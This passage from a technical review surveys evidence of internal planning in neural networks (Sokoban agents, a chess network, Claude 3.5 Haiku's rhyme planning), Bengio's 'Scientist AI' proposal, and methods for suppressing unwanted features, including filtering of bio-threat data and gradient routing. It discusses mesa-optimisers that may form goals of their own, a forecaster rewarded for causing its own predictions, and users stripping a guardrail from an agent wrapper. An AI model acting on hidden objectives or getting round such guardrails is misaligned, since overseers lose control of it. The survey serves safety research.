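| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also sometimes diverted the agent, though their effect varied widely. The probe patterns worked much better. During training, the plans became readable around the time the agent began to benefit from extra waiting time.

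Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stored its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes predicted the action at each future step only slightly better from the agent's activity than from the raw board. The agent seems to store its plan as directions attached to squares. A designer who searched only for a list of moves could have wrongly concluded that the agent had no plan.

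### Whether the Sokoban agent compares plans

A plan is only part of what Hubinger and colleagues mean by optimisation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguished having a plan from searching, which requires producing several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. On difficult levels, the paper's probe for box directions scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false predictions. Changing the corresponding activity redirected the box as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

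Their probe easily read the agent's own direction from the network's activity, scoring 72.3, but changing that activity altered the agent's behaviour as intended in only 7.1% of cases. They also looked for a value attached to each plan, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the agent did not search.

A year later, a partly overlapping team traced the network's weights and came to a different view. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found sets of numbers that each represent one direction of movement at every square. Filters extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. Where two routes compete, the one with the larger numbers suppresses the other.

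The researchers call this network a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function. Its weights provide good evidence that it builds, discards and chooses between partial plans. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker, because the same numbers serve as both the plan and its score. These numbers also don't account for the length of a route, although the training reward included a small penalty for every step. The agent usually takes short routes only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Anyone who inferred the agent's objective from its usual behaviour would have concluded that it preferred short routes, but its plan scores don't include that preference.

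### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that uses a transformer to suggest moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network on its own, using tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. They replaced the network's activity at one square of the board with that from a different position, then measured how much this reduced the odds of the correct move. The effect was unusually large for squares where pieces would land later in the best line. Disabling some of the attention heads gave further causal evidence of look-ahead.

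The network carries no memory from one move to the next, so the look-ahead must form within a single pass through its layers. The fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute in that pass, but *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network processes both positions up to seven moves ahead and alternative lines of play.

These results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues chose positions that were hard to judge without looking ahead, and Cruz found that look-ahead varied greatly between positions. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares lines of play.

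Even when look-ahead occurs, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network begins to find a solution and then loses it, and attributes the loss to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. A researcher who judged the network by its final answers would miss the look-ahead in these puzzles, and might predict the wrong move even after finding it.

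### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small transformer from Anthropic, can prepare the end of a line before writing the beginning, even though it writes one token at a time. They used a second network, trained to break the model's activity into features that people can interpret. When the model had finished the first line of a couplet, features for possible rhyming words became active at the line break, before it wrote any of the second line.

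At the line break, suppressing the feature for one rhyme and adding the feature for another changed how the second line ended. The same change at other tokens had no effect, so this model seems to select its rhyme at the line break.

The rule that tokens receive information only from earlier ones doesn't prevent a model from planning a rhyme, since every token in the second line can use information computed at the line break. Blocking that connection might not prevent it either, because the model could still compute a rhyme at later tokens from the last word of the first line.

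Work on other models has given mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku. It used steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activity, to change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models. But in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui largely failed to find planning in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, which they tested at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models, but when Ma and Rui swapped activity between texts, they found that only the 27-billion-weight Gemma-3 relied on that information.

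The difference may come from the tests. *What's the plan?* uses steering, which shows that a model responds to a pattern researchers add, perhaps at a greater strength than ever occurs naturally. Swapping activity is a better test of whether the model depends on what it normally stores at a given place in the network. Even if swapping gives a negative result, the model may store its plan elsewhere or in several places at once.

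*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model counts as planning only if the same internal representation helps produce both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". Some models met this standard in such simple cases, and removing the feature for the planned word changed their output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early but were less able to steer the whole line towards it, and "even large models seldom plan far ahead".

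### What happens without recurrence, depth or memory

The Sokoban agents provide the best evidence on whether structure can prevent planning, because researchers have trained several versions of them. Bush and colleagues looked for plans in four:

| Network | Passes per move | Memory between moves | New levels solved | Signs of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, 3 layers | 3 | Yes | 97.3% | Strong |
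| DRC, 9 layers | 1 | Yes | 94.2% | Yes |
| DRC, 1 layer | 9 | Yes | 84.9% | Yes |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | 1 | No | Not reported | Preliminary |

The second and third agents trained for 100 million steps and the other two for 250 million, so some of the lower scores may reflect shorter training. All three DRC agents perform nine layers of computation before each move, so they differ in how that computation is arranged but not in how much they do.

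Taufeeque and Quirke's team reported similar results for a DRC with one layer and one pass. That agent can still spread a calculation over several moves because it keeps its memory between them. Guez and colleagues found that a network of this size generalised less well than the larger DRC. When they trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the larger DRC's was 6.5 points lower.

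DRC agents can also get around a limit on computation per move. They sometimes walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces their reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plans improved faster while it circled than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent was apparently using extra moves to get extra computation, much as a language model can by writing out its reasoning.

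Circling wouldn't help an agent without memory, because it would return to the same board with nothing saved from its earlier calculations. Removing memory is therefore a more serious restriction, but how much it hurts performance depends on when the designer does it. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what a trained DRC had stored from earlier steps in the 59 sets of numbers that hold its paths. Its success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased 37 other sets.

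An agent trained without memory can learn to do well on easy levels, but the restriction greatly reduces its performance on harder ones. Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-pass DRC whose memory they reset at every step, and it still solved about 95% of the easy levels. They then built their medium-difficulty set from levels that this agent had failed ten times in a row. A nine-layer DRC with memory, trained on medium levels, solved 94% of new ones.

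This doesn't show that the memoryless agent didn't plan, because Guez and colleagues didn't look inside it. The ResNet in the table has no memory either, and its plans seemed to develop from layer to layer. In a separate comparison, Guez and colleagues' own ResNet solved 96% of easy levels, but it had 52.6 million weights, while DRC had 2 million.

Removing the grid had a larger effect than removing memory. An agent with ordinary recurrent memory, which flattened the board into a single list of numbers, solved only 74% of levels. The flattened version that the researchers tested with extra waiting time didn't clearly benefit from it. Local connectivity and weight sharing probably helped planning to form because they fit the rules of Sokoban, which are the same at every square and let each move affect only nearby squares.

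### Having a plan and having a goal

These studies show that networks plan, but planning alone doesn't show that a network has a goal. A model that prepares to end a line with "night" has chosen a word in advance, but this doesn't show that it has any goal outside the poem. A chess network that represents the best reply two moves later may be calculating what strong play looks like without separately representing winning.

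The Sokoban agent comes closest to having a goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to follow a poor plan and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. We would expect this from a system that pursues an outcome by whatever route is available. But during training, getting boxes onto targets always occurred together with the appearance of the target squares and with the reward. To find out which of these the agent pursues, researchers would have to separate them, as in the maze with blue doors, and see which one its plans follow.

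A network may also behave as if it had a goal without searching. A rule such as "turn towards anything red" could take the maze agent to red objects from almost anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A designer who excluded every form of search would therefore still have to check whether the network consistently steered towards particular outcomes.

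### The Scientist AI proposal

A designer who can't prevent planning can try to keep the system from having goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without acting in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They hope researchers could use it to develop still more capable AI, a task they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

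Dividing the system into two parts and restricting it to answering questions are structural safeguards. Another safeguard, a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, concerns the training signal. Bengio and colleagues also suggest restricting the system to counterfactual questions, which are about a situation that differs from the actual one. This limits how people use the system without changing its architecture or training.

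A forecast about a bank shows what the last two safeguards are for. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing if the system predicts survival, but a published prediction of failure would frighten customers and raise the chance to 90%. A system rewarded when its published predictions come true does better by predicting failure, because it is right 90% of the time instead of 80%. It would learn to cause the event it predicts. If training uses only fixed past data, no answer can earn a reward by changing events. Asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer also removes the incentive to influence customers.

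The proposal's structural safeguards are its weaker defence against internal planning. Some language models plan even though they only output text. A system that explains human behaviour also has to represent people's plans, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that a network could reuse this ability to optimise for itself. The main protection against goals is therefore the training objective, which never rewards an answer for its effects. Bengio and colleagues say that their methods would reduce the risk of agency, but they don't claim to prove that it can't form.

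An obvious objection is that users can turn the system into an agent without changing it. A short program could query the network for the action most likely to achieve some aim, carry it out, report the result and query again. The program and the network together would pursue the user's aim, even though the network would only answer questions.

Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that people build despite the risks. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the guardrail would block the action if the estimate were too high. This could make a cooperative user's agent safer, but a user who wants an unrestricted agent can leave the guardrail out. Whoever controls access to the Scientist AI would therefore have to detect and refuse such uses.

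## Architecture and training signals compared on the same feature

The Scientist AI proposal combines structural safeguards with a training objective, so even a successful version would not be evidence of how much either achieves alone. Image recognition allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers have tried to change how much networks rely on surface texture by changing the training images or the architecture. Changing the images had the larger effect, but few of the architectural changes were designed to exclude texture.

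### Repainting the training pictures

A cat in an ordinary photograph has a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network can recognise it by either. To separate the two, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. They ignored answers that matched neither object and calculated

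shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs had much lower shape biases, including 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the object's outline but replaces its texture with unrelated brushwork, so texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the earlier network, which had the same architecture.

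The change made the network worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Adding them to the training pictures recovered most of the loss, and a final round of training on them alone recovered the rest:

| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Ordinary photographs correct | Object detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

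The network in the last row was slightly more accurate than the original. But the 81% shape bias was measured on the network in the second row, so it doesn't show how much of the preference for shape remains after a return to ordinary photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets on the repainted pictures. Training on these pictures favors the use of shape, but a BagNet's receptive fields are too narrow for it to use overall shape, whatever its weights. With patches 9 pixels wide, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses for only 10.0% of new repainted pictures, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. With patches 33 pixels wide, the figure was 48.9%, so the repainted pictures still contained a good deal of useful local information.

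### Varying the data and the architecture separately

Repainting is an extreme change to the data. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried milder ones. They began with a standard step in training, which cuts a random piece from each photograph and enlarges it. The piece may cover as little as 8% of the picture, so it often contains fur but no complete outline. Cutting from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then distorted colours, blurred the pictures and added noise. Each row of this table adds one change to those above it:

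| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Ordinary photographs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Pieces covering at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to 75% of pictures instead of 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
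| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The first two changes did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, but all of them together lowered it by 5.5 percentage points. With all the changes in place, the training signal had halved the use of texture, but the network still classified nearly a quarter of the test pictures by texture.

Changes to the architecture had smaller effects. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over a small neighbourhood gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. When Hermann and colleagues also changed the training task, a ResNet-50 that first learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated scored 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on ordinary labels.

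The comparison is somewhat biased towards the training signal, because Hermann and colleagues added a series of data changes to reduce the use of texture but tested no architecture designed to block it. Their results are good evidence that the usual choices among image networks matter less than the data, but they don't show what an architecture designed to block texture could do.

Architecture did not prevent AlexNet or ResNet-50 from learning shape. Both learned to classify by shape when Hermann and colleagues trained them on pictures with conflicting shape and texture cues, using the shapes as labels. Shape information was present even in the networks that usually answered by texture. A probe on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified the shape in 77.9% of pictures and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A designer who changes the training pictures so that a network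 mostly answers by shape should likewise expect texture to remain readable inside it.

### Whether the networks relied on texture at all

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the conflicting pictures measure. The elephant skin in such a picture also contains colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may come from local shape. The skin usually fills the background as well as the object, so texture covers a much larger area than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

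Burgert and colleagues mainly object that when two cues conflict, a network's answer may follow the more conspicuous one, even if the network relies more on the other in ordinary pictures. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted large-scale shape by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the picture to grey.

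| | Large-scale shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

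The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was suppressed than when texture was, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relied mainly on local shape. However, their own measurements show that the treatments were not equally strong. A smoothing filter nearly identical to the one they used left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Some of the gap between 79.5% and 27.6% may therefore come from this difference in strength. They acknowledge that no treatment removes a cue completely, and that shuffling resembles some of the image changes used in modern training, which could inflate the results of networks trained that way.

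A designer could try to exclude texture by putting a fixed blurring filter in front of the first layer, an architectural constraint like the Philco network's Laplacian. The blur that Burgert and colleagues measured left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape, so such a filter would weaken texture more than shape. But fur and outlines both consist of fine detail, so no blur can remove the fur and keep all of the outlines.

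*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* disagrees with the earlier work about which cue the networks use, but agrees that training easily changes it. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, kept more accuracy than an ordinary vision transformer of the same size. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 in the same way on different kinds of picture. It relied most on local shape in everyday photographs and on colour in many medical images. It relied on texture more in aerial and satellite images than in the other two kinds. Architecture may still contribute, because EfficientNet depended heavily on local shape despite modern training, and nobody has systematically separated the effects of architecture and training.

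Later researchers have taken the criticism seriously. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives further examples of test pictures whose supposed texture contains outlines. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a method that moved a network's answers towards shape, and describes the result only as a shift in preference. A higher shape bias is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped relying on texture.

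### Symmetry from wiring and symmetry from data

A designer who wants a network to ignore an object's position or orientation is asking for a symmetry. A network f is *equivariant* to a transformation g if

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. If the output is a class, it should simply stay the same. Designers can build this into the wiring, or they can leave the wiring open and train on transformed copies of the data, which is called *data augmentation*.

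Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared 410 trained image classifiers. They measured how fast each network's output changed as they began to shift, rotate or shear a picture. For example, if a shift of a tenth of a pixel raises a score from 2.00 to 2.03, the rate is 0.3 per pixel. A perfectly equivariant network would have a rate of zero. Networks with higher accuracy generally had lower rates. Among networks of equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers and other designs, even to shifts, which convolution was meant to handle.

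Part of the reason is that convolution guarantees equivariance only to shifts by whole pixels. Suppose a row of eight pixels holds a wave with three cycles, and the network squares every value. Squaring doubles the frequency to six cycles, which eight pixels can't represent, so the resulting values are identical to those of a wave with two cycles. If the picture moves a quarter of a pixel to the right, this false wave moves three quarters of a pixel to the left. If the picture moves a whole pixel to the right, the false wave moves three pixels to the left, which looks the same as moving one to the right because the wave repeats every four pixels. The functions inside the layers of real networks, including transformers, create a similar problem.

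So Gruver and colleagues were comparing learned symmetry with an imperfect built-in symmetry. The 2019 fix of blurring before downsampling reduced the error, but larger networks, more data and better training reduced it further. Exact constraints did better in another of their tests, on handwritten digits rotated by any angle. A vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs and then trained on the rotated digits misclassified 1.14% of new ones. Six networks with built-in rotation symmetry misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%. The transformer beat four of them, but the best made about 40% fewer mistakes than it did.

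The networks' learned equivariance was also weaker on test photographs than on training ones, and weaker still on medical images, whether or not the networks were convolutional. Gruver and colleagues recommend built-in constraints when a task requires exact symmetry or generalization beyond the training data, as with molecules, whose properties do not change when they are rotated.

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained two transformers to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. If someone rotates, moves or mirrors the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the correct prediction changes in the same way. Only one of the transformers had this symmetry built in.

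With few training examples, the built-in symmetry helped a great deal. Augmentation closed the gap, but only when the ordinary transformer went through the same examples thousands of times, with a new transformation each time. When data were practically unlimited, augmentation made no difference, and the transformer with built-in symmetry had about half the error of the other for the same amount of computation. Brehmer and colleagues fitted the lowest error L that each could reach with C arithmetic operations:

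ordinary: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

built-in symmetry: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

At C = 10¹⁸, the first error is about 1.95 times the second. Extrapolated, the two curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, far beyond the 10¹⁹ that Brehmer and colleagues tested, but the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error. Operation counts also don't reflect how efficiently each design runs on real hardware. Two networks with the same count could differ by up to tenfold in training time, and the ordinary transformer is easier to run efficiently.

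Even the "ordinary" network had some constraints. Both transformers treated the pieces of a scene as an unordered set and computed a single movement and rotation for each object, so no object could bend. In early tests, keeping objects rigid had improved the predictions substantially. Brehmer and colleagues studied only one task, and they note that prominent models for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules have replaced built-in symmetry with augmentation.

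### A theorem about exact constraints

In these experiments, learned symmetry came close to built-in symmetry but was never exact. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, claims to prove that a similar shortfall is almost unavoidable. It considers constraints that apply to each output separately, such as the requirement that a classifier's class probabilities add up to 1. Most classifiers guarantee this for any weights with a final step called softmax, which divides each class's score by the total. The preprint claims that a network without such a step almost never learns to satisfy the constraint exactly on every input.

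A small formula with three trainable weights illustrates the idea:

f(x) = a + bx + cx².

Suppose the model is f(x) = a + bx + cx², the output should be 1 for every x, and the training examples are f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1. Every formula of the form 1 + c(x² − x) fits both examples perfectly, but only c = 0 satisfies the constraint. If training reduces the squared error in small steps, it ends at c = (c₀ − b₀)/2, where b₀ and c₀ are the random starting values of b and c. With b₀ = 0.3 and c₀ = 0.1, c ends at −0.1, and the output is 1.025 at x = 0.5 and −8 at x = 10.

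The general proof covers functions so smooth that any one satisfying the constraint on a sizeable region satisfies it everywhere. A network with more weights than it needs to fit the training examples can also fit an extra point where its output breaks the constraint. Some perfect fits to the training examples therefore break the constraint, and the same smoothness argument, applied to the weights, implies that nearly all of them do.

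The proof assumes that the network's activation functions are perfectly smooth, which excludes ReLU. It also assumes that the number of weights exceeds the number of training examples by more than one, that training reaches a perfect fit from a random start, and that the perfect fits form one connected set, which is known to be false for some datasets. The condition on the number of weights usually fails in language model pretraining, which uses far more tokens than the model has weights.

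The final step, which infers that training almost never finds perfect fits that satisfy the constraint because nearly all perfect fits break it, is also doubtful. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* argues that after any finite number of steps, training has zero probability of landing exactly on weights that satisfy the constraint. But the same reasoning gives zero probability of landing exactly on any perfect fit, and the argument assumes that training eventually approaches a perfect fit. In the small formula, the perfect fit with the smallest weights has c = 0, so a training method that favours small weights could approach it however rare it is among perfect fits.

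Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't cover most of the constraints a designer would use against an undesired feature. The proof doesn't cover equivariance or the requirement that an answer stay the same when a picture gets brighter, both of which compare the outputs for two inputs. The theorem also allows a trained network to come arbitrarily close to satisfying the constraint. It supports building in a constraint when any violation would matter, as in a payment system that must never create money, but it offers little evidence about whether training can make a shortcut too weak to do harm.

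### Passing one architecture's bias to another

The two methods overlap because a designer can use a training signal to copy the tendencies of an architecture. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Training the Untrainable* with a method they call guidance. They train a target network to reduce its task error plus a penalty for each layer. The penalty measures how much the structure of the layer's internal activity differs from that of a guide network with fixed weights.

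The guide can be a trained network, which passes on both what it has learned and the tendencies of its architecture, or a network with random weights. Anything useful that a random guide passes on must come from its architecture, because it has learned nothing. Guidance stopped fully connected networks from overfitting on ImageNet, that is, from fitting the training pictures but doing poorly on new ones. In some cases, using guidance only to set the starting weights was enough. Subramaniam and colleagues also used guidance to narrow the gap between simple recurrent networks and transformers.

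Training on many related tasks can produce a similar effect without a guide. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used *meta-learning* to find good starting weights θ and step sizes α. For each practice task, the network takes one training step,

θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the error on a few examples),

and they adjust θ and α to reduce the error of θ′ on other examples of the same task. In one experiment, the network had to recognise 20 handwritten characters from unfamiliar alphabets after five examples of each, where guessing would be right 5% of the time:

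| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, one step | Learned start, practice on ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

With learned starting weights, the transformer went from far behind the convolutional network to within about five percentage points of it. On a simpler task, where networks learned yes-or-no rules about pictures of coloured shapes from five examples, the gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from 8.2 points to 3.5.

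The last column shows the limits of this. When Bencomo and colleagues restricted the practice tasks to ancient alphabets, the transformer lost 34 points and the convolutional network only 5. The convolutional network had assumptions about images built into its architecture, while the transformer had to learn them from the practice tasks. All the architectures failed badly when they practised arithmetic that wraps around at numbers up to 20 and were then tested on arithmetic that wraps around at numbers from 21 to 40.

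Neither method changes the hypothesis space. A fully connected network that has learned to behave like a convolutional one can still compute every function it could before, and later training can undo the convolutional behavior, much as it could overwrite the weights from the genomic bottleneck. A designer can therefore use the training signal to reproduce an architecture's bias toward certain functions, but not its limits on what the network can compute.

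### When the training signal misses the feature

A designer can also train a network against an undesired feature. In *adversarial removal*, one network turns a text into a list of numbers, a second uses the numbers for the task, and a third, the adversary, is trained to predict the undesired attribute from them. Training rewards the first network when the second succeeds and the adversary fails. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

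In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network against an adversary, which was trained to predict attributes of each text's writer, such as gender or age, from the network's output. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance. But when they froze the network and trained a new classifier on its output, the classifier recovered the attribute substantially more often than chance. The result held across several tasks and datasets, and they warned against relying on the method to remove sensitive information.

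An adversary's failure, like any probe's, does not show that the attribute is gone, because an adversary can fail by always being slightly out of date. Suppose the first network stores the attribute as the sign of one number, and the adversary learns that positive means "woman". Training then pushes the first network to reverse the sign. The adversary learns the new code, the network reverses it again, and the adversary ends up being right about half the time. Yet if the network were frozen at any point, a new classifier could be trained to recover the attribute perfectly from that number.

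An architectural constraint cannot easily replace a training signal when the undesired feature is a writer's age. A lender can delete the ethnicity field from its records, but clues to a writer's age are spread across spelling, slang and subject matter. A constraint that removed all of these would leave little of the text.

The training signal can't rule out other shortcuts because nothing in the data distinguishes them from the intended feature. If every X-ray of a sick patient in the training set carries a hospital's mark, and no other X-ray does, a network that detects the mark fits the data as well as one that detects the disease. This ambiguity underlies the Dreyfus dilemma, and only the network's inductive bias can determine which of the two features it learns.

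The designer can break the tie through data by covering up the mark or adding it to X-rays of healthy patients, but has to suspect the mark first. Geirhos and colleagues could repaint ImageNet because they already suspected texture. Architectural changes have the same requirement, since a designer can't disconnect an input without knowing that it matters. Controlling how the data are collected, as Dietterich did by randomizing the order of the insect photographs, is the exception because it also works against shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

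### Keeping features out of language models

It is especially hard for a language model's architecture to exclude dangerous knowledge, because dangerous and harmless knowledge arrive through the same input and connections. The most direct training method is to leave the dangerous material out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models had little of this knowledge and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

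To test how durable the effect was, the researchers trained the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models given earlier safeguards after their main training. But when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the models could use it, because filtering had kept out the facts and left the general ability to reason about them. Filtering therefore suits knowledge that appears in a recognisable set of documents much better than it suits a tendency such as flattery, which a model could pick up from almost any conversation.

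*Inoculation prompting* is used when a designer wants a model to learn from examples that also contain something undesirable. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals. They also used the method to reduce the broader misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

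They suggest that the instruction works by making the undesired trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives Spanish a probability p of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. Under the usual error measure, −ln p, training pushes up the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. This is 0.9 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. The model can still speak Spanish when asked, and a similar instruction may bring the trait back. The designer also has to name the trait beforehand.

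*Gradient routing* combines a training signal with a fixed structure. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The designer reserves some of the network's weights for an undesired subject and labels the examples that deal with it. Each training step then changes a weight w by

−η · m · (gradient of the error for w),

where η is the step size and m is set by the label. For a labelled example, m is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the others, so the example can change only the reserved part. After training, the designer deletes that part. Dividing a network into modules doesn't determine which module learns what, as the experiments on modular networks found, and gradient routing supplies the missing instruction.

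The main advantage of gradient routing over filtering is that it can tolerate mistakes in the labels. If a filter misses 1% of a million documents, those 10,000 documents train the whole model. In gradient routing, the reserved weights have already learned the subject from the labelled documents, so they tend to handle the missed ones too. The error on the missed documents is then small, which leaves less for the other weights to learn from them.

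Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They removed one language from a model trained on stories in two languages, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, their method removed more of the target knowledge than data filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a standard method of making a trained model forget. The models were small. Deleting the reserved weights also does not remove anything the rest of the network learned about the subject, so that has to be tested separately.

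### The methods side by side

The table compares what each method gives a designer and what it requires. The figures for the requirements come from different tasks and networks, so they are only rough.

| Method | Guarantee | Precision | Cost to ability | What the designer must know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard restriction on inputs or wiring | Holds for all data and training signals if the running system matches the proof | Low, because it blocks everything that needs the same information | Slight if the task doesn't need that information, severe if it does | Every input and connection that can carry the feature or a substitute |
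| Ordinary choice of architecture, such as convolution or attention | None | Low | Varies with the task | Which features each architecture favours |
| Changed or augmented training data | None; texture answers fell from 48.4% to 23.3% | Moderate, because the changes also affect other cues | 5.5 points for milder changes, 16 for repainting alone | The feature, and a way to break its link with the label |
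| Guidance or learned starting weights | None; later training can undo the effect | Low, because a whole set of tendencies passes over together | Often a gain, but it shrinks on unfamiliar tasks | A guide network or practice tasks with the right bias |
| Adversarial removal | None; a new classifier can recover the attribute | Aimed at one attribute | Depends on how much the task needs the attribute | Labels for the attribute |
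| Data filtering | None, though the effect survived 10,000 steps of hostile training | One subject at a time | No measurable loss on unrelated subjects | Which documents contain the knowledge |
| Inoculation prompting | None; a prompt may bring the trait back | High, since it can separate two traits in the same examples | Little extra computation | A description of the trait |
| Gradient routing | Deletes the reserved weights, but other weights may hold the feature too | One subject at a time, with some tolerance for wrong labels | Some loss of related knowledge | Labels for many of the examples, and which weights to reserve |
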